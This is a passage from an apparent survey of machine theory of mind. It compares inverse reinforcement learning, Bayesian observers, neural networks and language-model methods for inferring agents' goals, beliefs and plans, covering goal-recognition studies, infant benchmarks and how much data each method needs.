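| Family | Commitment | Partial plans | Reconsideration | Consistency with belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | None | None, because a policy covers every situation in advance | At every step | Usually assumes that the agent knows the facts |
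| Bayesian theory of mind | None in the food-truck model | Rarely | At every step, as beliefs change | Yes, including false beliefs |
| Neural networks | As much as the training agents showed | Not separately represented | As in the training agents | Learned, if at all |
| Methods built on language models | Easy to describe in words, but rarely part of the calculation | The same | No fixed rule | Varies from system to system |

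The result in the Bayesian row depends on the model. The food-truck student recalculates the best action at every step, so after a push he would go to the nearer of two equally good trucks. One of the models in the earlier maze experiments held the agent's goal fixed. It would predict that everyone carries on to the original restaurant, but it cannot represent an agent giving up. The version with changeable goals lets the agent switch at any moment but does not represent a reason for switching.

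A network like ToMnet could learn to predict commitment from the paths of people who show it. If it were trained on the paths of reward maximisers, it would learn to predict switching instead. In either case, nobody could identify which part of the embedding represents the plan.

A language model can easily write that Nadia intends to swim and won't be tempted by a film. But systems that combine language models with Bayes' rule mostly assign probabilities to goals and beliefs, not to plans the agent has adopted. ROTE's programs come closer to representing such plans in one respect, since a program can keep an agent in one mode until some condition changes.

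### Inferring goals from plans that fail

One Bayesian method does represent plans explicitly. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) model an agent that plans a little way ahead, acts, and then plans again. At each step, the agent follows its current plan without replanning if the plan covers the situation. If the plan has run out or something unexpected has happened, the agent searches for a new partial plan.

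The search stops after the agent has considered a limited number of situations, η. The model draws this number at random each time from a negative binomial distribution, which makes very short and very long searches unlikely. With the settings in the main tests, the average is 38. The agent is more likely to explore a situation s next if it looks cheap:

P(explore s) ∝ exp(−[c(s) + h(s, g)] / γ)

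Here c(s) is the cost of reaching s, h(s, g) is a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal g, and γ sets how random the search is. When the search stops, the agent heads for the last situation it selected, which is usually a promising one.

This attributes the agent's mistakes to its planning, whereas softmax rationality attributes them to its individual actions. In one maze, an agent wants a blue gem behind two locked doors, and each key works only once. The agent uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the gem, without noticing that it should have collected two other keys first, and gets stuck. An observer that assumed good planning could not easily explain this behaviour as an attempt to get the blue gem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' observer infers that the agent wanted the blue gem but didn't look far enough ahead.

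The observer keeps a set of hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan. As the agent moves, the observer gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the move and replaces those that fit badly. It extends a hypothetical plan only when the agent reaches the end of it, so it never has to work out a complete plan for every goal.

The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the agent's path. The second Bayesian IRL method had an unrealistic advantage, because it was given in advance the states the agent would visit and could concentrate its planning there.

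| Task | Possible goals | Partial-plan observer | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL with advance knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

Ordinary Bayesian IRL did no better than guessing on the gem and server tasks because it couldn't finish planning in the time allowed, so these results mainly show that partial plans save computation. In the gem mazes, the partial-plan observer took less than a second per step on average, compared with about two and a half minutes for ordinary Bayesian IRL.

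Eight people judged the agent's goal at several points along ten paths, six of them inefficient or failed. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the partial-plan observer's and at 0.51 with the better-informed IRL method's. In one maze, the agent headed towards the side with a yellow gem, then turned back for a second key. People and the partial-plan observer changed their judgement of the goal to the blue gem, while the IRL method still favoured the yellow one because it treats undoing a step as a plausible slip.

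Many of the test paths came from the same planning model that the observer assumed. On paths from five people, the observer was right 79% of the time in the gem mazes and 73% with the blocks.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the partial plans intentions, in Bratman's sense, and the description is mostly fair, because the agent follows a plan without reconsidering it and fills in the details later. But the model draws the agent's goal once and never changes it. If a push took this agent off course, it would always make a new plan for the same restaurant, whereas 30% of people switched. It would also keep its goal after wasting the only key that could reach the gem, which is blind commitment. The model has no second desire for a commitment to restrain, so it can't explain why people at a crossroads avoid the path that keeps both restaurants within reach.

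### Recognising goals with a planner

Researchers in symbolic AI had been working on a related problem, goal recognition, since the 1980s. Early systems compared an agent's actions with a library of known plans. This method can identify the agent's plan as well as its goal, so it fits naturally with a BDI agent that has its own plan library. But Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* that the method suits settings where the possible plans are known in advance, such as video games.

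Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner removed the need for a plan library in 2009. Their observer uses an ordinary planning program to work out the plans from a description of what each action does and a list of possible goals. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (Rosa, Honorio and colleagues, 2026) summarises the approach as treating a goal as more likely if the observed actions fit an optimal or nearly optimal plan for reaching it.

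In the 2010 version, the observer solves two planning problems for each goal G. It finds the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions O, and the cost of the cheapest plan that does not. The difference between them gives a probability:

Δ(G) = cost(G, with O) − cost(G, without O)

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β Δ(G)))

If including the observed actions makes a plan cheaper, Δ is negative and the actions are good evidence for the goal.

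Suppose the coffee is two steps to the right and the tea is five steps to the left. A back way to the tea takes seven steps. The observer sees the agent take one step to the left, and then another.

| | Coffee, after one step | Tea, after one step | Coffee, after two steps | Tea, after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest plan with the observed steps | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Cheapest plan without them | 2 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
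| Δ | 2 | −2 | 4 | −2 |
| P(O given the goal), with β at 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| Probability of the goal, with an even prior | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

A plan for the coffee that includes one step to the left takes 4 steps, because the agent has to come back. The observer assumes that the agent wants exactly one of the two drinks and only compares how well the agent's path suits each, so it doesn't need to know how much the agent values either.

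Although this method is symbolic, it shares little with BDI models. It assumes that the agent has a single goal it never drops, and usually that the agent knows all the facts. It also fails on the agent that wasted its key. No plan that includes the observed actions can reach the blue gem, so the method treats the cost of such a plan as infinite and gives the true goal a probability of zero. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed their method partly to avoid this problem.

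Solving two planning problems per goal is also slow. Ramon Pereira, Nir Oren and Felipe Meneguzzi developed a faster method based on landmarks, which are steps that every plan for a goal must include. The observer works out each goal's landmarks in advance, then calculates the fraction the agent has completed. If the agent has completed three of four landmarks for making tea and one of three for making coffee, tea scores 0.75 and coffee 0.33, so the observer picks tea.

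### Learning to recognise goals

A planner needs someone to write an exact description of what every action does. In 2022, Leonardo Amado, Reuth Mirsky and Felipe Meneguzzi replaced this description with reinforcement learning. Their program, GRAQL, learns by trial and error to reach each possible goal, and builds a table for each goal that scores every action in every state. To recognise an agent's goal, it compares the agent's actions with each table and picks the goal whose table matches them most closely.

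A table can't cover continuous movement unless the space is first divided into small squares. DRACO, which Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2025) introduce in *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization*, uses neural networks instead, so it can learn from images or the raw positions of a robot arm. It trains a separate policy for each goal, rewarding movement toward that goal. It then measures the average distance between what the agent did and what each policy would have done, and gives the highest probability to the goal with the smallest distance.

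The policy for each goal can be suboptimal, as long as it resembles the behavior of an agent pursuing that goal more than the behavior of an agent pursuing another.

Nageris and colleagues compared DRACO with GRAQL and with Ramírez and Geffner's planner in small grid worlds. The table gives each method's F-scores, where 1 is perfect. An F-score combines the share of the method's chosen goals that were right with the share of the right goals that it chose.

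| Grid and share of actions seen | DRACO | GRAQL | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals, 10% | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Three goals with lava, 10% | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| Three goals, 30% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Three goals with lava, 30% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Nageris and colleagues conclude that DRACO does best when observations are scarce, but the planner beat it in both tests with lava. In the two-goal grid, the planner always included the right goal but scored low because it rated the other one just as likely. That tie may have been correct, since an optimal agent in this grid can take six of its nine steps without revealing its goal. When at least half of the actions were visible, all three methods scored perfectly.

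On the robot arm, DRACO was clearly better than GRAQL, which had to divide the space into 0.03 cm squares. DRACO trained in about 14 minutes, while GRAQL took more than 18 hours. The planner couldn't run on this test without a new symbolic description of the arm.

### Language models as goal recognisers

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could recognize an agent's goal without being trained to do so. The prompt contained the same information a planner would get: the rules for each action, the starting state, the possible goals and some of the agent's actions in order. The problems involved stacking blocks, moving around a campus, delivering packages and running a dock with robots, and had about 14 possible goals on average.

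The table gives the percentage of problems in which the true goal was among those that the method ranked joint first.

| Method | 10% of actions seen | 50% seen | All seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 44.8 | 69.0 | 98.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3 | 76.7 | 96.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 | 45.5 | 78.5 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 | 36.4 | 44.8 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 24.5 |

GPT-OSS-20B's lead at 10% is misleading because it named about five goals at a time, while the landmark method named one or two. On average, 28% of GPT-OSS-20B's picks were right, compared with 39% for the landmark method. Given all the actions, however, it named few goals and was slightly more precise than the landmark method.

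GPT-4o did no better with the whole plan than with a tenth of it. Gusmão and colleagues take this as a sign that it relied on general ideas about which goals are likely rather than on the evidence. In one case, it wrote that no goal involved a certain block when several did. Qwen often gave no answer at all, so its scores are a poor measure of how well it recognises goals.

Surprisingly, the small open model GPT-OSS-20B beat GPT-5.4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time. It probably did better because it reasoned more, producing between 7,000 and 11,000 tokens (pieces of text) per problem, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4. The prompt also asked for the scores before the explanation, so a model that didn't reason beforehand could only justify scores it had already given. Gusmão and colleagues chose this order deliberately and haven't yet tested the reverse.

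The prompt also didn't mention that some of the agent's actions might be missing, which the landmark method assumes. Some models detected that the listed actions couldn't directly follow one another. Responses included labeling the sequence impossible and giving every goal the same score.

The recognisers differ most in what someone has to supply before they can start.

| Recogniser | What someone must supply | What the program works out |
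|---|---|---|
| Planner | Rules for every action, the starting state and the possible goals | The cost of plans with and without the observed actions |
| Landmarks | The same | The steps that every plan for each goal must include |
| GRAQL | A simulator with separate states and actions, and the possible goals | A table of action values for each goal |
| DRACO | A simulator, the possible goals and a measure of distance to each | A neural policy for each goal |
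| Language model | The planner's information, as text | A probability for each goal, in one answer |

All five need a list of possible goals and cannot infer a goal that isn't on it. For example, a host who had listed only tea and coffee would never infer that the guest was looking for the bathroom.

### Whose plans are in the test?

A recogniser's score also depends on where the test plans come from. Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, point out that the standard test problems all come from one family of planning programs, which search forwards using rough distance estimates. Other agents might reach the same goal in quite different ways.

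They therefore used a planner to generate five different plans for each goal and tested the landmark method on them. In one example with blocks, the method recognised the goal from only one of the five plans when half of the actions were missing. The table shows its average precision (the share of its chosen goals that were right) under a lenient rule and a strict one.

| Share of actions seen | Goal counts if recognised from at least one plan | Goal counts only if recognised from all five |
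|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 13% |
| 50% | 90% | 54% |
| 100% | 95% | 93% |

Abdelwahed and colleagues conclude that the landmark method has a planner bias, which the older tests had hidden. Its accuracy at 10% visibility was 85% on the old problems and 76% on the new ones. (These figures also count goals that the method correctly rejected, so they aren't comparable with those from the language-model study.)

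But the 76% comes from the strict rule. If recognising a goal from three of the five plans is enough, the figure is 82%, and at 50% visibility the new result of 97% is slightly better than the old 95%. A strict rule lowers scores even without any bias. A recogniser that is right about each plan 70% of the time, independently, will be right about all five only 17% of the time, whichever planner produced them. The method also did almost equally well under both rules when every action was visible, which suggests that missing actions lowered its scores more than unfamiliar plans did.

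The results show that success with one plan for a goal does not guarantee success with another. The learned recognisers may have the same problem, because the agents in DRACO's tests also learned by reinforcement learning, though with a different algorithm. Neither set of tests included people, who sometimes keep heading for one restaurant even after the other has become nearer.

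## How much data each method needs, and of what kind

Like the goal recognisers, the four families of methods start from very different things, and calling some of them "data-hungry" mixes up at least five kinds of cost:

- observations of the individual whose mind the program infers
- recorded behaviour of other agents, which the program trains on
- mental-state labels, which record what agents actually believed or wanted
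- knowledge written by hand, such as how the world works and how agents plan
- computing time at the moment of inference

ToMnet needed a lot of data for training but little about each new agent. Mao and colleagues cite Jara-Ettinger's estimate that it needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old. A baby who learned this way would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day. But ToMnet's samples came from simulated agents, which can produce as much behaviour as researchers want, and the labels for this task recorded only what each agent did. Once trained, ToMnet used at most ten past episodes of a new agent.

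The table gives examples of each cost from the studies in earlier sections.

| Cost | Inverse reinforcement learning | Bayesian theory of mind | Neural networks | Methods built on language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations of the individual | 5,000 time steps for the simulated animal with two food boxes | One path per food-truck scene | Up to 10 past episodes for ToMnet | One video per question for BIP-ALM |
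| Behaviour of other agents | Over 100,000 miles from 25 taxi drivers | None for the food-truck model | 32 million samples for ToMnet | 1,000 videos for BIP-ALM, besides the text its language models learned from |
| Mental-state labels | None for the taxi drivers | None, though people's judgements set β | None for predicting actions, but reports of beliefs for ToMnet's belief head | Goals and beliefs for BIP-ALM's 1,000 videos, none for MindZero |
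| Knowledge written by hand | 22 road features and a map of over 300,000 segments | A planner, a model of what the student can see, and the prior | The layout of the network and its training targets | A prompt, and often a rule for combining probabilities |
| Computing time at inference | About 2.5 minutes per step in the gem mazes | Under a second per step in the same mazes, with partial plans | One pass | Many calls to a language model for AutoToM, one pass for MindZero |

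These figures come from different tasks, so they say more about what kind of thing each method needs than about how much of it.

### How many demonstrations are enough?

Maximum-entropy IRL learns from the average feature totals in the demonstrations, so errors in those averages limit what it can learn. Suppose the designer uses k features and scales each one so that its total for a trip lies between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, guarantees with probability 1 − δ that every average is within ε of its true value if the number of independent demonstrations n satisfies

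n ≥ ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²)

With 22 features, as in the taxi study, and δ and ε both set to 0.05, about 1,360 trips are enough. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of trips needed, but using ten times as many features increases it by only a third. The formula doesn't depend on the number of states. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 method for matching an expert has a similar guarantee.

Such guarantees are for the worst case, and programs often manage with far fewer demonstrations. They also cover only how well the program performs, and inferring the strength of a preference can take much more data. In the earlier example, a person took coffee on seven days out of ten, and the observer concluded that tea was worth 1.3 points more to them. If p is the share of days with coffee, the standard error of that estimate is roughly

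1 / (β √(n p(1 − p)))

which comes to 1.4 points after ten days. The error is larger than the estimate, so ten days can't even establish that the person prefers tea. After a hundred days at the same rate it would be 0.4 points.

The estimate is worse for people whose choices hardly ever vary. With β at 0.5, someone who takes coffee on 98% of days values it 7.8 points above the alternative, compared with 9.2 points for someone who takes it on 99% of days. An observer would have to watch for a long time to tell these two people apart.

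### Learning from 110 million trips

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes and colleagues, 2024), the largest published application of IRL, used far more data than this to infer what travellers care about when they choose a route. According to Rawat and Rust, the study used 110 million trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters that reflects how people trade off factors such as traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting policy improved route quality by 16 to 24% worldwide.

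The formula above helps explain why so many trips are useful. An error of 0.05 is small for a feature like motorway driving, which makes up a large part of many trips, but too large to be useful for a road that only one trip in a million includes. Even 110 million trips would include that road only about 110 times.

Computation was as much of an obstacle as data because IRL requires repeated planning. With 100 million states, even the simplest planning method can take 10^16 operations per round, although road networks need fewer because each road leads to only a few others.

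Barnes and colleagues simplified the road graph, divided the work by region so that many computers could share it, and started each calculation from a better first guess. They also combined two kinds of planning in an algorithm called Receding Horizon Inverse Planning. For a set number of steps, it uses a policy that gives every route some probability, then it switches to a planner that looks only for the best route. The policy is more robust but takes more computation, so engineers can choose how much computation to use by setting the number of steps.

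Nearly all of this data is the behaviour of other agents. The study estimated what travellers in general prefer, but learning that one particular driver avoids hills would not take 110 million trips.

### Eight videos of the same agent

Methods are easier to compare when they all see the same few observations. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) presents such a test, based on experiments with infants. In each episode, the observer watches eight short videos of an agent, a plain shape moving around a grid. It then sees two possible endings and should be more surprised by one of them.

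In the preference task, the agent goes to the same one of two objects eight times, and then the objects trade places. In the expected ending, the agent goes to its usual object in the new place. In the unexpected ending, it goes to the usual place, where the other object now is. An observer that has learned only where the agent goes will be surprised by the expected ending.

The other four tasks test whether the observer understands that

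- another agent may have a different favourite
- an agent may settle for its second choice if walls surround the first
- an agent fetches a key only when a barrier blocks its way
- an agent takes an efficient route, unless it has been inefficient before

Before the test, programs can train on 28,000 simpler episodes that always end as expected. Some of these show two objects right next to the agent, while others show the agent travelling to a single object. To pass the preference task, a program has to combine what it learned from both kinds.

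Gandhi and colleagues trained three networks modelled on ToMnet. They couldn't test standard IRL because it requires trying out policies in the agent's world, and the Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB) supplies only recordings. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues avoided this problem with their model, HBToM, by writing the rules of the grid world themselves (*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, 2022).

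*Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants* (Hein and Diepold, 2022) used a transformer that reads video. *Neural Reasoning About Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2023) introduced IRENE, a network that represents each scene as a graph of objects and their spatial relations. The table shows how often each program gave the right ending the higher surprise score. Guessing would score 50%.

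| Task | Best of the three original networks | Video transformer | IRENE | HBToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 48.3 | 80.8 | 48.5 | 99.7 |
| Different agents | 50.3 | 49.2 | 74.9 | 99.2 |
| Unreachable favourite | 81.6 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 99.7 |
| Efficient routes | 88.8 | 77.1 | 94.7 | 96.0 |
| Fetching a key | 79.9 | 84.7 | 71.5 | 98.5 |

The two newer networks matched HBToM on some of the five tasks but did not beat it on any. All of these networks are small and date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how a large current model would do.

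One of the original networks scored only 26.3% on the preference task, because it had learned the agent's favourite place instead of its favourite object. The other two mostly predicted that the agent would go to whichever object was closer. The video transformer learned preferences quite well but didn't associate them with particular agents.

More training data didn't always help. When Bortoletto and colleagues left out the training episodes with keys, IRENE's score on the key task rose from 71.5% to 80.4%. Without those episodes, the network ignored barriers and predicted that the agent would go straight to the object, which is right in two of the three versions of the test. The barrier surrounds the agent in the training episodes but surrounds the object in the test. IRENE seems to have only partly transferred what it learned from the first arrangement to the second.

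### How HBToM works, and what it was told

HBToM gives each agent a set of probabilities θ for picking each object as a goal and an efficiency β, the constant in the softmax rule. In each video, the agent draws a new goal from θ and plans a route to it. The model is hierarchical because each goal applies to a single video, while θ and β stay the same across videos, so each video adds to what the observer knows about the agent.

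The observer starts with no idea which object the agent likes. If there are two objects and the agent has picked one of them k times in n videos, the probability that it will pick that object next is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

After eight visits to the same object, this is 0.9. For an agent the observer has never seen, it is 0.5.

HBToM measures surprise partly by how much its probabilities for the agent's goal shift during the ninth video. If the agent goes to its usual object, the shift is 0.1, which a small classifier converts to a plausibility of about 99%. If it goes to the other object, the shift is 0.9 and the plausibility about 1%. For a new agent, the shift is 0.5 whichever object it chooses, and the plausibility is about 50%. The model makes similar calculations for changes in the agent's apparent efficiency and for actions that no goal explains well, then multiplies the three results.

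HBToM needed very little data. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues didn't use the 28,000 training episodes, and tuned its classifiers on just 220 episodes they generated themselves. But they also specified how the agent moves, the penalty for each step and how keys remove barriers, and supplied a planner. The program read every object's position from a file instead of finding it in the video.

Several parts of the model also match particular tests. It keeps separate preferences for each agent, which the task with different agents requires, and it removes unreachable objects from the agent's list of goals, which the task with the walls tests. The designers knew what BIB would test and could build in the relevant concepts, whereas the networks had to learn them from episodes that never showed the test situations.

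The 220 tuning episodes were also more useful than their number suggests, because they resembled the test episodes and included implausible endings, which BIB's training set leaves out. Bortoletto and colleagues declined to compare IRENE with HBToM for this reason and because HBToM makes strong assumptions.

HBToM's lead could come from its planner, its built-in idea of a lasting preference or its tuning episodes. Nobody has removed these one at a time, so it's unclear how much each contributed. Reading positions from a file doesn't explain the lead, since IRENE used the same files and still scored no better than chance on preferences.

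### The same test with infants

In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (2023), Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues showed BIB's videos to 11-month-olds over Zoom. Infants tend to look longer at things that surprise them, so the researchers timed how long the infants looked at each ending. They tested efficient and inefficient agents separately, which turned BIB's five tasks into six. Fifty-eight infants took part in the main experiment, with 47 to 49 in each task.

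The infants were reliably more surprised by the unexpected ending in only two of the six tasks. They expected the agent to go to its usual object instead of its usual place, though this result was barely significant (p = 0.049), and they expected an efficient agent to stay efficient. They showed no clear difference in the other four tasks. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that some of these were confusing for other reasons. For example, the infants had never handled the strange key, and a new agent may have attracted their attention just by being new.

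The three networks didn't resemble the infants much. An imaginary observer that was never surprised would have matched the infants' looking times more closely than any of them. HBToM's near-perfect scores don't make it infant-like either, because a program that behaved like these infants would do badly on several of BIB's tasks.

Comparing the infants' eight videos with the 28,000 episodes from which networks failed to learn the same thing understates the infants' data, because an 11-month-old has already spent nearly a year watching people and may have been born with some expectations about them. The eight videos are only the first of the five requirements. Gandhi and colleagues also point out that nobody has tested whether infants would benefit from the networks' background training.

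### Testing on unfamiliar situations

A second benchmark, *AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021), gives a Bayesian model and a network the same training data. Its 3D animations show an agent that walks, climbs and jumps to reach objects. The four scenarios cover preferences, efficient movement, hidden obstacles, and how much effort an agent will make for each object. The observer watches one to four videos of an agent, then rates how surprising a further video is. All 1,920 training trials have expected endings.

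The network, ToMnet-G, is a version of ToMnet that represents the scene as a graph. The Bayesian model, BIPaCK, has a physics simulator and a planner. It assumes that agents want objects and avoid effort, and uses the training trials only to estimate parameters such as the strength of gravity and the cost of each movement. Both models received the true positions of everything in the scene. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model gave the surprising video the higher surprise rating.

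| Training | ToMnet-G | BIPaCK |
|---|---|---|
| All types of trial | 90 | 96 |
| All but the tested type, within one scenario | 65 | 94 |
| All but the tested scenario | 71 | 94 |

A single human observer would get about 91% right, so the network did about as well as people on familiar types of trial. It did much worse on new types. For example, it got only 5% of pairs right when the surprising video showed the agent passing through a wall and the network had not trained on that type. The network in the middle row also had less training data, since it trained on part of a single scenario, but the one in the bottom row trained on three of the four scenarios and still did much worse than BIPaCK.

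Even on familiar trials, ToMnet-G had sometimes learned a shortcut. In two types of preference trial, the agent never chose the object behind the harder obstacle, so the network could predict its choice from the obstacles alone. It got all of these trials right, but scored only 57% and 67% on the two types where the obstacles didn't predict the choice.

Bortoletto and colleagues also wanted to test IRENE on AGENT, but couldn't reproduce the benchmark because its creators had not released the code. They found no other paper that had used AGENT by the end of 2023, so there are few results to compare with its original scores.

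### What a designer's knowledge is worth

These results support the claim that Bayesian models need less data, if "data" means recorded behaviour. The designer supplies much of the information that a neural network would have to learn from recordings.

In *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, Treger and Ullman (2025) measured how much less training data a network needs when it is given one piece of knowledge. They trained two copies of a network to predict where something would move next. People, animals and hands followed an object to its new place, while things like suitcases and books repeated their earlier path. The copies differed only in that one also received a label saying whether the moving thing was animate.

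With 320 training examples, the copy of the network with the label was always right, while the copy without it was right about 80% of the time. Four times as many examples raised the unlabeled copy's accuracy only to 87%. The label had no built-in meaning, so the network still had to learn how animate and inanimate things behave. The copy without the label could in principle have worked out the same distinction, since each kind of thing always behaved in the same way.

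In a harder test, the moving things were new to both networks, but earlier frames showed how each thing behaved. The copy with the label was again always right, while the other was right 65% of the time. Treger and Ullman chose a label that exactly separated the two behaviours, and a label for colour would presumably not have reduced the amount of data needed.

A prior can save data in the same way. HBToM's formula above is a special case of the one for ToMnet's simplest agents, with two options and α set to 1. If the designer knows that agents nearly always stick to one object, α can be 0.01, and the probability that an agent will repeat its choice becomes

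(1 + 0.01) / (1 + 0.02) = 0.99

after one video, compared with 0.67 when α is 1. ToMnet learned to make this kind of adjustment from 1,000 training agents. A designer can do it by changing one number, but has to know the right number already.

### When the knowledge is wrong

Suppose the designer sets α to 0.01, but the agents pick their favourite object only 70% of the time. In three cases out of ten, the first video will show an agent choosing the object it likes less. The observer will then assign a 99% probability to the agent choosing it again, when the true probability is 30%. Further videos will correct this mistake, because the model gives mixed preferences a low but nonzero prior probability.

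More videos can't correct an assumption built into the model. If an agent alternates between a red object and a blue one, HBToM will give each object a probability of 0.5 after eight videos, and still will after eight hundred, because it treats each choice as a separate draw from θ. A network trained on alternating agents could predict the next choice after seeing one or two.

AGENT includes an example of a wrong assumption. BIPaCK sometimes overestimated the cost of jumping relative to walking, so it predicted that the agent would go round a low wall when the agent jumped over it. Its accuracy on this type of trial was 85% after training on all scenarios and 75% when the whole scenario was left out of training. Watching the agent first helped it correct the cost, and without that step its accuracy in these cases would have been 10 to 15 points lower.

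The knowledge supplied to a model doesn't have to be exact. BIPaCK used a different physics simulator from the one that produced the videos, and replaced every obstacle with a box and every agent with a ball. HBToM treated continuous movement as steps on a grid. Both still did well because these simplifications rarely changed which route was best.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that the main limitation of models like theirs is the work of designing them, which grows as environments become more realistic and goals more complex. The rules of a kitchen, for example, are much harder to write than those of a grid world. To adapt a neural network to a new kind of agent, engineers need new recordings, which may be expensive, but they can often collect them without knowing what is different about the agent. To repair a Bayesian model, they first have to work out which assumption failed.

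## Reading and editing the inferred mind

It's easier to work out which assumption failed when a person can read what the observer has inferred. But interpretability covers three different properties of the variables inside an observer:

- A named variable stands for something people recognise, such as the agent's probability that there is tea.
- An accurate variable matches the agent's real mental state.
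- An editable variable changes the prediction correctly. If someone alters its value, the predicted behaviour changes as the agent's behaviour would if its mind changed in the same way.

Naming a variable after a mental state doesn't guarantee that it is accurate or editable. HiVAE has an embedding named "belief", but nothing in its training makes that embedding match what a pedestrian believes. Even an accurate variable may not be editable. ToMnet's belief head learned to predict where agents would report each object to be, but ToMnet doesn't use this output when it predicts actions, so changing the output wouldn't change the predicted action.

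### Editing a reward function, a posterior and an embedding

The numbers in a reward function usually have clear names, such as the worth of tea. They are accurate only if the designer's assumptions are right. Editing them can also fail, even if they fit the observed behaviour perfectly before the edit.

The tea drinker and the door lover, for example, open the left door equally often. Suppose the agent is a tea drinker, but the observer has inferred the door lover's rewards. To predict what the agent would do if it stopped liking tea, the observer sets the reward for tea to zero. This leaves the left door worth 8 points and the right door worth 4, so the observer predicts that the agent will still go left 88% of the time, when in fact it would go right 88% of the time.

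After seeing an agent act, a Bayesian observer has a posterior, a set of updated probabilities for what the agent believes and wants. Suppose the agent takes the coffee once without finding out about the tea. The observer is 62% sure that the agent prefers coffee, and gives it an 8% chance of walking to the far room next time. If the host now shows the agent the tea, someone can set the agent's probability of tea to 1 in the posterior and leave its preferences unchanged. The predicted chance of walking to the far room then rises from 8% to 32%.

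This edit changes what the agent thinks from now on. Learning that the agent had known about the tea all along would instead change the observer's view of what the agent was thinking when it acted. The agent's earlier choice would then be stronger evidence that it prefers coffee, and the predicted chance would be only 14%. A Bayesian model can distinguish the two cases because it represents the agent's belief at each moment, but the quality of its answers still depends on its planner and prior.

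An embedding has no named variables. Rabinowitz and colleagues hoped that ToMnet's summaries of behaviour would make artificial agents easier to understand, without anyone having to redesign the agents to reveal their internal states. ToMnet's information bottleneck separated some of the differences between agents, but people had to name them afterwards. Swapping in another agent's whole embedding changed the predictions, but this is a much cruder edit than changing one belief.

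### A network with separate beliefs and desires

The HiVAE team has since built a network meant to have all three properties. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated pedestrians on a map with 24 destinations in six categories, such as food, study and exercise. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and may falsely believe that some destinations are closed, when all of them are open.

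For each trip, the simulator picks a category according to the pedestrian's preferences, then a destination in that category that the pedestrian thinks is open. The pedestrian walks there by a nearly shortest path. The network sees ten of the pedestrian's past paths, five recent ones and the current path so far. It has three output parts, or heads:

- The desire head uses the ten past paths to estimate how likely the pedestrian is to want each destination.
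- The belief head uses the past and recent paths to estimate the probability that the pedestrian thinks each destination is open. If someone often went to a café but hasn't been there lately, they may think it is closed.
- The goal head predicts where the pedestrian is going now.

The goal head calculates

P(goal) = softmax(F(π̂, b̂, z_now))

where π̂ is the desire head's 24 probabilities, b̂ is the belief head's 24 probabilities, z_now is an embedding of the current path, and F is a small neural network. The training data were 2,040 trips by 15 pedestrians, and the simulator supplied the correct answer for every head. Errors about beliefs counted five times as much as errors about desires or goals.

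The goal head does not receive the embeddings of the past and recent paths. If it did, it could learn the pedestrian's habits from them and ignore the named outputs, and editing a belief would then have no effect on the predicted goal. Doering and colleagues built a control network with the same inputs, labels and training, but with a goal head that does receive the raw embeddings. Its belief head could output that the pedestrian thinks the café is closed while its goal head predicted a trip to the café. Comparing the two networks separates the effect of restricting the goal head's inputs from the effect of the extra labels.

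The restriction doesn't force the network to use beliefs, however. The goal head can still rely on desires and the current path.

### Predicting destinations and detecting false beliefs

The table shows how often each method's first choice was the true destination. A random guess would be right about 4% of the time.

| Method | Half the path, familiar pedestrians | 90% of the path, familiar pedestrians | Full path, familiar pedestrians | Half the path, new pedestrians |
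|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that sees only the current path | 28.0% | 51.5% | 44.4% | 26.5% |
| Network that also sees earlier paths, without mental-state labels | 31.5% | 47.2% | 45.8% | 28.8% |
| Control with mental-state labels | 31.5% | 48.8% | 47.9% | 27.5% |
| Structured network | 36.3% | 58.5% | 55.6% | 36.1% |
| Informed Bayesian model | 34.8% | 67.7% | 93.1% | 40.4% |

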